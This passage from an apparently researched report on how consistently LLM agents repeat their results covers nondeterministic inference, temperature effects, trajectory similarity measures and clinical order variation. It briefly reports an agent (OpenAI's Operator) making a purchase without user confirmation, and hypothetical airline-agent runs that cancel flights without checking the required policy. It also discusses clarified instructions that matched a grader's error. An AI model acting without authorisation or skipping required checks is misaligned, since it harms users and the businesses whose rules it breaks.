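after a failure: *m* × (1 − ICC)

For DeepSWE-preview, the two rates are about 74% and 14%. The difference between them always equals the ICC, so the ICC measures how much a recorded result helps predict the next one. For agent A, which always solves the same tasks, the rates are 100% and 0%. For agent B, which has a 60% chance on every task, both rates are 60%, so the recorded result doesn't help predict the next one.

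Sediqin and colleagues observed this pattern on Agents' Last Exam. Among tasks whose grade changed, recorded passes lost an average of 0.12 to 0.31 points on a 0-to-1 scale when repeated, depending on the agent, and recorded failures gained 0.27 to 0.67. The paper acknowledges that these numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a pass that changes can only go down and a failure that changes can only go up. The average over all tasks is a better test, and it hardly changed (see the first section).

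A single recorded run can be misleading. On one task, Gemini's recorded run had a perfect score, but all five repeats scored 0. This task counts as stable because the five repeats agree with each other. In 16 of the 181 stable results for the five agents, the repeats agreed on a different grade from the recorded run's.

The effect can mislead developers who test a change only on the tasks their agent failed. With DeepSWE-preview, a change that does nothing would appear to fix 14% of those tasks. Developers can avoid this by rerunning the old version on the same tasks and comparing its results with the new version's.

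Whole benchmark scores also tend to fall when the test is repeated, if the published score was the best of several runs. Qwen3-32B's best total with R2E-Gym, 26.4%, was 2.5 points above its average, so a competitor who repeats the test will probably get a lower score even if nobody made a mistake.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The share of tasks with mixed results grows with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance to get a different result. On a task with *p* = 0.6, the chance of a mixed result is 48% after two runs, 72% after three and 91% after five. The same agent may therefore look steady after three runs and erratic after ten.

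Converting every figure to the share of tasks on which two runs disagree removes this problem. With three runs, it is exactly two-thirds of the mixed share. With five runs, the method used for DeepSWE-preview gives a range, unless the study reports the number of successes on every task:

| Agent and tasks | Runs | Mixed results | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 37% | 15–20% |
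| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 27% | 11–14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Terminal-Bench | 5 | 27% | 11–15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 5 | 42% | 17–23% |
| Average of 14 agents, scientific software | 3 | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini, scientific software | 3 | 39% | 26% |
| Astra, scientific software | 3 | 9% | 6% |
| GLM-5.1, Java projects | 5 | 50% | 26% |

The 28% for scientific software and DeepSWE-preview's 37% represent about the same amount of disagreement, although the 28% looks better. The amount of disagreement is also almost the same for Gemini's 39% and GLM-5.1's 50%.

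Even the last column doesn't show which agent is the most consistent, because consistency also depends on the tasks. A benchmark with many very easy or very hard tasks makes any agent look consistent. Geng and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, while Podivilov and colleagues chose everyday ones. Astra's results might vary more or less from run to run on the Java projects.

How often an agent repeats its own results can depend a lot on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's grade changed between runs on 18% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam (95% confidence interval 10% to 31%), the lowest rate of the eight agents that Sediqin and colleagues tested there. On Terminal-Bench, its result changed on 42% of tasks (31% to 54%), tied for the highest rate of five agents. The intervals do not overlap, but the agent's settings may also have differed, since the Terminal-Bench runs came from a public leaderboard.

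The definition of a change also varies between studies. On Agents' Last Exam, a move from partial success to a pass counts as a change, while most other benchmarks have no partial grade. *SaaS-Bench* takes the best partial score from up to three runs of each task, and for four models this was about 8 points higher than the score from one run. The difference shows that the models' work varied between runs, but it can't be converted into a rate of disagreement, because a partial score can rise without a failed task becoming a successful one.

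Studies differ in whether they count technical faults as inconsistency. If a connection breaks during a run, Mustahsan et al. record a failure because users would experience one. Sediqin et al. and Geng et al. try to identify and exclude such runs because they want to measure the agent. Both choices are defensible, but an agent on an unreliable connection would look less consistent in the first study than in the other two.

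## Why does the same agent get different results on the same task?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the computers that run them do not always round numbers the same way. Websites, simulated users and graders also vary from run to run. Turning off random word choice removes less of the variation than one might expect and can make an agent perform worse.

### Sampling and temperature

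A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(*z*/*T*) / (sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all tokens)

*T* is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 the likelier token's probability rises to 69%, and at *T* = 0.2 it rises to 88%. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

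Evaluators can also keep the random draws but fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that every run draws the same numbers. In practice, neither method produces the same text every time, because the scores can still change slightly between runs.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the total can depend on the order of the numbers. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that can't represent anything between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

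- If the small numbers come first, they make 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- If 0.0016 and 1 come first, they make 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same total.

Such a small error matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy answers to the same question that were identical until one word. At that point in the first answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the software chose it instead.

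*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that when a graphics processor (GPU) repeatedly multiplies the same two matrices, the result is the same every time, down to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation for the changing order, which is that a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order.

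The main cause is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive at that moment. The software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that this varying load is the primary reason nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic, whatever kind of chip they run on. A change in other users' traffic can therefore make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved.

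A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the same prompt with greedy decoding produced 80 different answers.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects benchmark scores by running four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always with greedy decoding. For a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On a larger set of problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Models that write short answers varied much less.

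The 9-point difference amounts to fewer than three problems, because the competition set has only 30. It is also a difference between hardware settings, not between repeated runs on one setting.

Rounding errors probably add little variation when an evaluator samples at a normal temperature and averages many runs. Yuan and colleagues also averaged 16 sampled runs per problem in each of six settings. In BF16, the averages for the same model had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which they attribute largely to limited precision. But if the within-task variance is about 0.1, random sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points over 480 runs (this report's calculation), and the observed figure was still 1.2 in the more precise FP32 format.

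### What repeatable inference fixes and costs

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so the same request gets the same answer however busy the server is. In the test with 1,000 runs, they reduced the 80 different answers to one.

Deterministic kernels are slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% for matrix multiplication. The slowdown can be larger for a whole job. One job described in the forum thread took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with deterministic kernels.

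Batch-invariant kernels also don't make results match across different types of GPU, because each type may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Even the same GPU can end up using different kernels, because some software times several and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this search on the same GPU, the software chose a different kernel for one of nine matrix sizes, because some kernels were almost equally fast.

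There are several other remedies:

- Running everything in FP32 makes divergence rare, but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.
- LayerCast, developed by Yuan and colleagues, stores most of the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.
- ReproFuse, developed by Cooper and colleagues, also fixes the order of additions. The parts of the model that it covers gave identical results on three types of GPU, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.
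- LLM-42 generates text quickly, checks it against a slower deterministic calculation and goes back if the two differ. Only requests that need repeatable output pay for the check.

Only whoever runs the model can use these methods, so a customer of a hosted model is limited to what the provider offers. The methods also guarantee the same output only for the same input, and an agent's input includes everything its tools return.

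### How one early difference spreads

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one. If two runs differ by a single word, the model calculates slightly different probabilities from then on, and another difference becomes more likely. Sooner or later the runs take different actions and get different results from their tools, so they are no longer working with the same information. The two Django runs in the first section diverged this way.

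Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token at which each pair differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold, the median position was token 5 at its usual temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at a temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at zero. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) delayed the split by only a sentence or two.

Even a much smaller risk of divergence would separate most long runs. If two runs had a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging at each token, they would still be identical after 20,000 tokens only about 14% of the time.

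Two runs of an agent almost never produce the same text, but they usually either both succeed or both fail. Bjarnason and colleagues expect more variation on longer tasks, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow. That is plausible, but they tested only one benchmark, and a longer run also gives an agent more time to notice and correct a mistake.

### What happened at temperature zero

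The same experiment shows what greedy decoding does to an agent's scores. Each cell gives the average accuracy over ten runs of the benchmark and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points:

| Agent | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
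| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread between runs for any of the six agents, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's accuracy by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Devstral-2's results hardly changed at temperature zero, but its usual temperature is only 0.2, so the change in setting was much smaller. An evaluator can't learn how consistent an agent is at its normal temperature by testing it at zero, because the agent can behave very differently at the two settings.

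### Computer use with and without randomness

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate the causes of variation. The experiments used OSWorld, a benchmark on which an agent looks at screenshots of a desktop computer and does everyday jobs in programs such as a browser or a word processor. GPT-5, running in a scaffold called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so its results were mixed on about 42% of the tasks.

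GPT-5's provider requires a temperature of 1, so the researchers tested greedy decoding on three smaller models. They combined it with batch-invariant inference, which Bjarnason and colleagues did not report using. The table gives accuracy and pass^3, the chance of three successes in three runs:

| Agent | Accuracy, usual | pass^3, usual | Accuracy, deterministic | pass^3, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
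| Qwen3-VL-8B with Agent S3 | 0.329 | 0.222 | 0.293 | 0.166 |
| OpenCUA | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.259 | 0.180 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.253 | 0.152 | 0.290 | 0.205 |

OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 improved on both accuracy and pass^3, while Qwen got worse on both. If repeated runs had been identical, pass^3 would have equaled accuracy. Instead, the gap between them narrowed only from 0.101 to 0.079 for OpenCUA and from 0.101 to 0.085 for UI-TARS-1.5, and it widened for Qwen. Removing the random draws and the effect of batch size therefore left most of the variation in place.

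The most likely explanation is that the screenshots differed. A clock in the corner of the screen changes the input, and so does a page that loads half a second late. In a second experiment that supports this explanation, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock (the bar of program icons), none of which should affect the tasks. Psychologists would call these altered desktops parallel forms of the test. The researchers compared three runs on the usual desktop with a set of three in which two used altered desktops. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557 and GPT-5's from 0.454 to 0.416, though only Claude's fall was statistically significant. Kimi 2.5's stayed at about 0.36.

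The researchers also had the model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then follow that plan in every run, still with greedy decoding. This brought Qwen's pass^3 back to 0.219, almost where it had started. OpenCUA's rose slightly further, to 0.188, but UI-TARS-1.5's fell back to 0.169. If a fixed plan is bad, the agent follows it in every run.

### Clearer instructions, and what the agent learned from the grader

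An instruction with several reasonable readings can also cause variation, if the agent chooses one reading on one run and another on the next. To test this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions so that they stated what the grader would check:

| Agent | Instructions | Accuracy | pass^3 | pass^3 / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 0.576 | 0.454 | 0.79 |
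| GPT-5 | clarified | 0.681 | 0.576 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | original | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | clarified | 0.731 | 0.673 | 0.92 |
| Kimi 2.5 | original | 0.508 | 0.357 | 0.70 |
| Kimi 2.5 | clarified | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.69 |

The last column, calculated for this report, shows the chance that a task solved on one run is also solved on two more runs. It rose for GPT-5 and Claude but not for Kimi, which solved more tasks without becoming more consistent on the ones it solved.

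These gains need careful reading, because the rewriting model saw the evaluation script. One task asks for the addresses of five self-service visa machines in Shenzhen, but its grader mistakenly accepts only three. The clarified instruction asks for three, and the agent went from no successes in three runs to three in three. The original request was clear. The agent had failed because the grader was wrong, and it then succeeded because the new wording matched the grader's error.

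In another task, the agent has to add the researcher Yann LeCun's details from Google Scholar to a spreadsheet. The clarified version gives his profile's address, the file path and the column order. Success rose from 0% to 100%, partly because the agent no longer had to search for the page. In both examples the agent had failed every time before the clarification, so clarifying the task raised accuracy but did not reduce variation between runs.

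To catch rewrites that had gone wrong in this way, the researchers reviewed tasks whose results had changed sharply and corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand. Twenty of these rewrites had made the task impossible, including one that told the agent to darken a picture it was supposed to brighten, and five had made it trivial. The researchers did not count the visa task as a problem.

In the experiment, telling an agent what the grader checks made it succeed more often and, for two of the three models, more consistently. These gains are an upper limit on what clearer instructions could achieve in normal use, because real users have no evaluation script to copy from and may not have decided on the details.

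In a further test, closer to an ordinary conversation, a language model playing the user told the agent what was wrong after a failed attempt, and the agent could try again up to five times. With the original instructions, GPT-5's pass^3 was 0.632 with this feedback and 0.557 when it was told only that it had failed. For Kimi, the figures were 0.634 and 0.496. In one task, the user asked the agent to "Make Times New Roman the default Font." The agent changed the open document, but the user meant all new documents, which a real user could have clarified if asked.

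In one of the less ambiguous cases, Claude was asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". It turned off that setting, but the grader checked a different one, the delay before the computer counts as inactive. The simulated user had information about what the grader checked and gave it to Claude.

Finally, the researchers gave agents written advice based on their own earlier successes and failures. Starting from the clarified instructions, two rounds of advice raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 0.576 to 0.618 and then to 0.651. Kimi's rose from 0.382 to 0.435, then slipped to 0.424, while Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.632, then recovered to 0.662. The researchers suspect that Claude's preference for writing code led to changes that the model writing the advice could not see. The gains suggest that some of the variation came from agents switching between good and bad strategies. This method requires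 someone to label each earlier run as a success or failure, which a benchmark can do automatically but most workplaces can't.

### Users, websites, crashes and graders

Simulated users, such as the customer in τ-bench, also add variation. Even with its temperature set to zero, the simulated user could reply differently if the agent changed a word. Variation in either model therefore causes more variation in the other.

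Live websites can change between runs. In the Google Scholar task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list search errors, login pages and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block bots) among the ways a run can fail. A site that shows a CAPTCHA on only some visits will produce mixed results even if the agent does exactly the same thing each time. Evaluators can avoid this by testing on a saved copy of the site, but then they don't find out how the agent handles CAPTCHAs.

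Sometimes a run stops before the agent has finished, for example because of a time limit or a lost connection. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, propose counting separately how often a run ends normally and leaves something that the grader can read, whether or not it is correct. They call this the valid completion rate. If each task either succeeds or fails, then

share of runs that succeed and end normally = valid completion rate × success rate among valid runs

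Suppose an agent always solves a task when nothing breaks, but one run in ten crashes. Its success probability is 0.9 and its within-task variance is 0.09, all of it due to crashes. A more robust scaffold might reduce this variance, but better instructions would not. The software around the model is not always the cause of a crash, though. Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds with several models and found that the best scaffold depended on the model and the benchmark. They also note that a run can end abnormally and still earn credit, so evaluators should not assume that every crash is a failure.

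Language-model graders can be inconsistent too. If a grader randomly gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, two runs of an agent that always succeeds will receive different grades 9.5% of the time, which would look like inconsistency in the agent to someone who saw only the grades.

Comparing a model's verdicts with people's gives some idea of which verdicts to distrust. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 compare pairs of programs written to evaluate agents. The model chose the same overall winner as the majority of three human experts in 39 of 40 cases, but matched them on only 75% of the separate judgments that made up the result. It matched them 97.5% of the time on whether a program measured relevant things, and 50% of the time on the quality of the plan behind it. The study covered evaluation programs rather than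 agents' work, and a model can disagree with people yet give the same verdict every time. But a grader without a clear standard is also more likely to give a different verdict when it grades the same run again.

### When the retest comes later

Runs on the same afternoon normally use the same model on the same servers, but a retest a month later may not. The provider may have updated the model, moved it to different GPUs or changed the software that serves it, without changing the model's name. Yuan and colleagues found that new hardware alone can change most of a reasoning model's answers in BF16. These changes come from rounding errors, which shouldn't make the model better or worse on average, but on a small benchmark they could make it appear to have improved or declined.

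Documented cases are hard to find, because outsiders rarely know what a provider has changed. The clearest one came from a prompt template rather than the model itself. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2, Meta's open model, inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed slightly, and up to 37.6% of them appeared to give different outputs on different GPUs. The researchers almost blamed the hardware, but the problem disappeared once they fixed the date in the template. Agents that check the time or read recent web pages can't avoid such changes in their input so easily.

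With hosted models, the cause may never become clear. One example is the unexplained rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6's grade changes, described in the previous section.

An evaluator can at least detect that something changed, by running each task several times on both dates. Let *p* be the agent's success probability on a task at the first date and *q* its success probability at the second. Two runs on the first date disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two on the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A run from each date disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)². Averaged over the tasks, this gives (an own derivation)

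disagreement between dates − average disagreement within dates = mean of (*p* − *q*)²

If nothing has changed between two dates, runs from different dates disagree as often as runs from the same date, apart from chance. If runs disagree on 12% of tasks within each date and 16% between dates, the difference of 0.04 is the mean squared change in the tasks' success probabilities, so those probabilities have typically moved by about 0.2. This comparison detects change even when gains and losses cancel out and the total score stays the same.

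Comparing the results of an agent that runs on a provider's model on two dates can't show what caused a change. To narrow down the cause, the evaluator can also run a second agent on both dates, using an open model that they host themselves and keep unchanged. If the second agent's results also shift, the websites, the grader or the test environment have probably changed. If only the first agent's results shift, a change by the provider is the more likely cause.

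## Does it matter if an agent takes different steps each time?

Differences in an agent's steps matter when the steps cost money, break a rule or change something outside the agent. Otherwise they often don't matter, as when an agent looks up the same two facts in a different order on each run. The usual measures compare sequences of steps but not the effects of those steps, so they don't separate harmless differences from serious ones.

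### The same result by different routes

Suppose a customer gives an airline's agent a booking number and asks it to cancel the flight. The airline requires the agent to read the cancellation policy before it cancels anything, and in this case the policy allows the cancellation. Four runs might go like this:

- Run 1: look up the booking, read the policy, cancel, confirm to the customer
- Run 2: read the policy, look up the booking, cancel, confirm
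- Run 3: cancel, look up the booking, read the policy, confirm
- Run 4: look up the booking, cancel, confirm

All four runs leave the database in the same state and give the customer the same message, so a grader that checks only the database and the message passes them all. But runs 3 and 4 broke the airline's rule, and would have cancelled the flight even if the policy had forbidden it.

Rabanser and colleagues compare trajectories in two ways. Both methods take every pair of runs of a task and average the results.

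The first compares how often each type of action occurs. If an action makes up a share *p* of one run and *q* of the other, and *m* is the average of the two shares, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

½ × (sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*)) + ½ × (sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*))

with both sums taken over the types of action. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no action in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the divergence.

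The second compares the order of the actions. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer sequence. For example, turning run 1 into run 3 takes two edits, deleting "cancel" from third place and inserting it at the front. Each run has four actions, so the score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

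Here is how the other runs compare with run 1 (an own calculation):

| Run | Frequency score | Order score | Average | Read the policy before cancelling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 | No |

Run 2 made a harmless change and run 3 made a dangerous one, but their scores are identical. Run 4 never read the policy, yet it counts as the most similar to run 1.

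Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) use the same two measures in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, but point out that these measures ignore the details of each action and may penalize valid alternatives. For instance, cancelling the wrong customer's flight would count as the same action as cancelling the right one.

### Similar actions, varying order and cost

When Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench, the frequency scores were substantially higher than the order scores. They call this a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar types of action on each run but vary the order. They conclude that agents need more stable planning.

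By definition, however, the order score can never be higher than the frequency score (derived for this report). If two runs use actions in different proportions, turning one into the other always takes some edits, but reordering actions also takes edits and leaves the proportions unchanged. Only the size of the gap between the scores is therefore informative about agents. Even a large gap could come from harmless reordering, as in run 2, and would then not be a sign of poor planning.

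The same study measures how much the resources that an agent uses, such as money, time and calls to a model, vary between runs of a task. For each resource, it divides the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. Then

resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, the score is 0.82, and if the two are equal, it is 0.37. To show why this matters, Rabanser and colleagues imagine a data-analysis agent that gets the same request twice. The first time it makes 3 tool calls and uses 1,000 tokens, and the second time it makes 47 calls and uses 50,000 tokens. Such an agent is hard to budget for, even if it always gets the right answer.

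Resource consistency was noticeably lower on GAIA, where agents search the open web, than on τ-bench. For most models it also fell on harder tasks. The Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on those tasks, which the researchers call a "try harder" strategy. The measure covers only successful runs, so that failures don't distort it, but a company also has to pay for failed runs, including any that repeat the same steps until they reach a time limit.

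### Do agents that repeat their steps succeed more often?

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, 1,140 runs in all. The tasks included scheduling a meeting and adding up the value of a shop's stock. The models ran at a temperature of 1. The ten tools were simulated and always gave the same reply to the same call, so any variation came from the models.

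The study uses two main measures:

- Tool sequence similarity is the order score described above, applied to the names of the tools.
- Argument consistency compares the details that the agent gives each tool. At each step, it divides the number of details that two runs share by the number of distinct details in either run. If both runs create a calendar event with the same date and time but different titles, they share two details out of four, so the score is 0.5.

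Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Some of this gap comes from matching arguments by step number. If one run makes an extra call at the start, every later step is compared with the wrong one, and argument consistency can fall to zero even though the sequences differ only by that call. The agents' final messages to the user were word-for-word the same less than 5% of the time, even when the tool sequences matched.

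Yagubyan then graded every run and found 77.1% of them correct. For combinations of model and task with high sequence similarity (0.90 or more), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for those with low similarity. The paper's text describes these groups as split at the median, but a chart shows almost the same figures for the top and bottom thirds, with 77% for the middle third.

The correlation between argument consistency and correctness was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are benign, but that is too strong. Even if the calculation included all 114 combinations of model and task, the 95% interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.30, so a modest link remains possible. The grading rules also check only certain arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the date of a meeting, so differences in the others couldn't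 make a run incorrect.

The link between tool sequences and correctness also comes partly from how correctness is scored. A run counts as correct only if the agent used every tool listed for that task, so an agent that leaves out a listed tool on some runs fails those runs and lowers its sequence similarity.

Yagubyan suggests that companies compare the first two tool calls of each run with those of a reference run and flag any difference, since 60% of first differences occurred in those two steps. But the agents made only about two calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones, so there were few later steps at which they could differ. The correctness figures also compare different combinations of model and task, so they don't show whether, among ten runs of one task, the unusual run is the one that fails.

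### Would forcing one path improve accuracy?

A hard task can make an agent both vary its steps and fail. If difficulty causes both, making the agent follow one path would remove the variation without making the task easier.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) has enough data to examine this explanation. Four models answered each of 200 HotpotQA questions ten times. These questions require facts from more than one document. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions where they took at most two distinct paths in ten runs, and on questions where they took four or more. The last column gives the difference for only the 132 easiest questions, judged by how often all four models got them right.

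| Model | Correct, two paths or fewer | Correct, four paths or more | Difference, points | Difference on easy questions, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 |

On easy questions, the differences shrink for the other models and vanish for Claude, although there is also less room for a difference when nearly every answer is right. On questions of medium difficulty, all four models still did better when they took fewer paths, but the groups were small. Mehta calls difficulty the main confounder. For three of the models, steady behavior is probably still somewhat connected to correctness.

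An agent can take similar steps each time and still get the answer wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, each model took at most two different paths but mostly gave the wrong answer. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Making an agent follow the same path every time would preserve such errors.

The order of the steps may matter less than which tools an agent uses. Bouchard and Chauhan tested how well several measures of similarity between runs, including scores based on the frequency and order of tool use, predicted success. They used five models and four sets of multi-step tasks, and compared one run of each task with three other runs of it. The best predictors were usually the overlap between the sets of tools used, ignoring order and repetition, and a language model's judgment of whether two runs had reached the same outcome. But the uncertainty was large,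 and no measure worked well for every model and task set.

Only an experiment that changes an agent's consistency can show how consistency affects accuracy. The fixed-plan experiment on computer use, described in the previous section, had mixed results because an agent with a bad plan followed it every time.

In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to behave more uniformly. A language model judged whether the actions in two runs were equivalent, contradictory or neither, and a small network learned to predict, at any point in a run, how much disagreement was still to come. They rewarded the agent for keeping that prediction low, whether or not it solved the task.

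Average progress rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and in seven it also varied less between runs. But the agents didn't always complete more tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark, training cut disagreement between runs by 53%, but the share of runs that fully succeeded fell from 29.7% to 25.0%. On another benchmark, τ²-bench, the same model's progress became more variable relative to its average. Abichandani and colleagues traced the increase to a task that the agent now failed more often, and acknowledged that their method may reinforce unsuccessful behavior.

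These results show that an agent can become much more uniform without completing more tasks. But they come from only eight tasks with eight runs each, and the fall on ToolSandbox was 3 runs out of 64, which is too little evidence to show that uniform behavior lowers accuracy.

### Different orders for the same patient

Differences in arguments are harmless when an agent rephrases a search, but not when it changes a dose. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the orders that clinical agents issued across repeated runs under the same conditions. They used MedAgentBench, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated access to a hospital's record system, where it can record measurements, request medication and refer patients. They ran two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 tasks that can involve such an order, five times per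 task at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs.

Two runs counted as different if their orders differed in content or destination, or if only one run issued an order. The researchers also counted each kind of difference separately. For clinical content, they ignored timestamps and the wording of labels, and compared only things like codes, doses and recorded values. Apart from the first and last rows, each figure in the table is a number of tasks out of those on which the agent issued an order at least once:

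| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing on some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Destination differed | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average disagreement between two runs | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered both numbers under the code for systolic (upper) pressure, another entered 118 under the code for diastolic (lower) pressure, and a third entered 77 under the diastolic code. In another task, one run requested a gram of magnesium and another recorded an observation instead.

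Where an agent sends a request also matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses that the agents had used. The record server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. During the benchmark, the agent gets a success message in both cases, because the benchmark checks only that the order is readable and never sends it to the server. An agent that uses the wrong address therefore has no reason to correct it.

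A missing order can be correct, since some tasks call for an order only if a test result is low or out of date. Llama may have wrongly placed an order on some runs or wrongly omitted one on others, and the study doesn't separate these errors. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order on those 26 tasks, Llama declared itself finished, so it usually hadn't run out of time.

Much of this variation did not show in the benchmark's verdicts. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's orders differed on all 43 tasks, but the grader marked all five runs as failures on 22 of them. The same was true of all ten tasks on which Qwen's orders differed. A developer who saw five failures might look for one cause, even though the agent had sent the order to the wrong place on one run and issued no order on another.

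The study doesn't show that successful agents are inconsistent in this way. No agent passed every run of a task while changing what it ordered, apart from the wording of a label. Both models were also weak, passing 18% to 31% of runs, and the researchers had compressed them to four bits per parameter. When they reran Qwen at eight bits, its orders still differed on the same ten tasks, but the misdirected orders disappeared and missing orders became more common. A larger model might show none of these problems, and Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that the problems occur and that a score can hide them.

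### Fixed paths or flexible ones

The strongest reasons for wanting an agent to take the same steps each time are practical. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding agent that adds input checks to a login form, starting sometimes with the web page, sometimes with the server and sometimes with the tests. Even if the final code is right, the varying order makes the work harder to review and undo. They also argue that comparing the steps an agent takes in different runs could have given warning before OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without asking its user to confirm.

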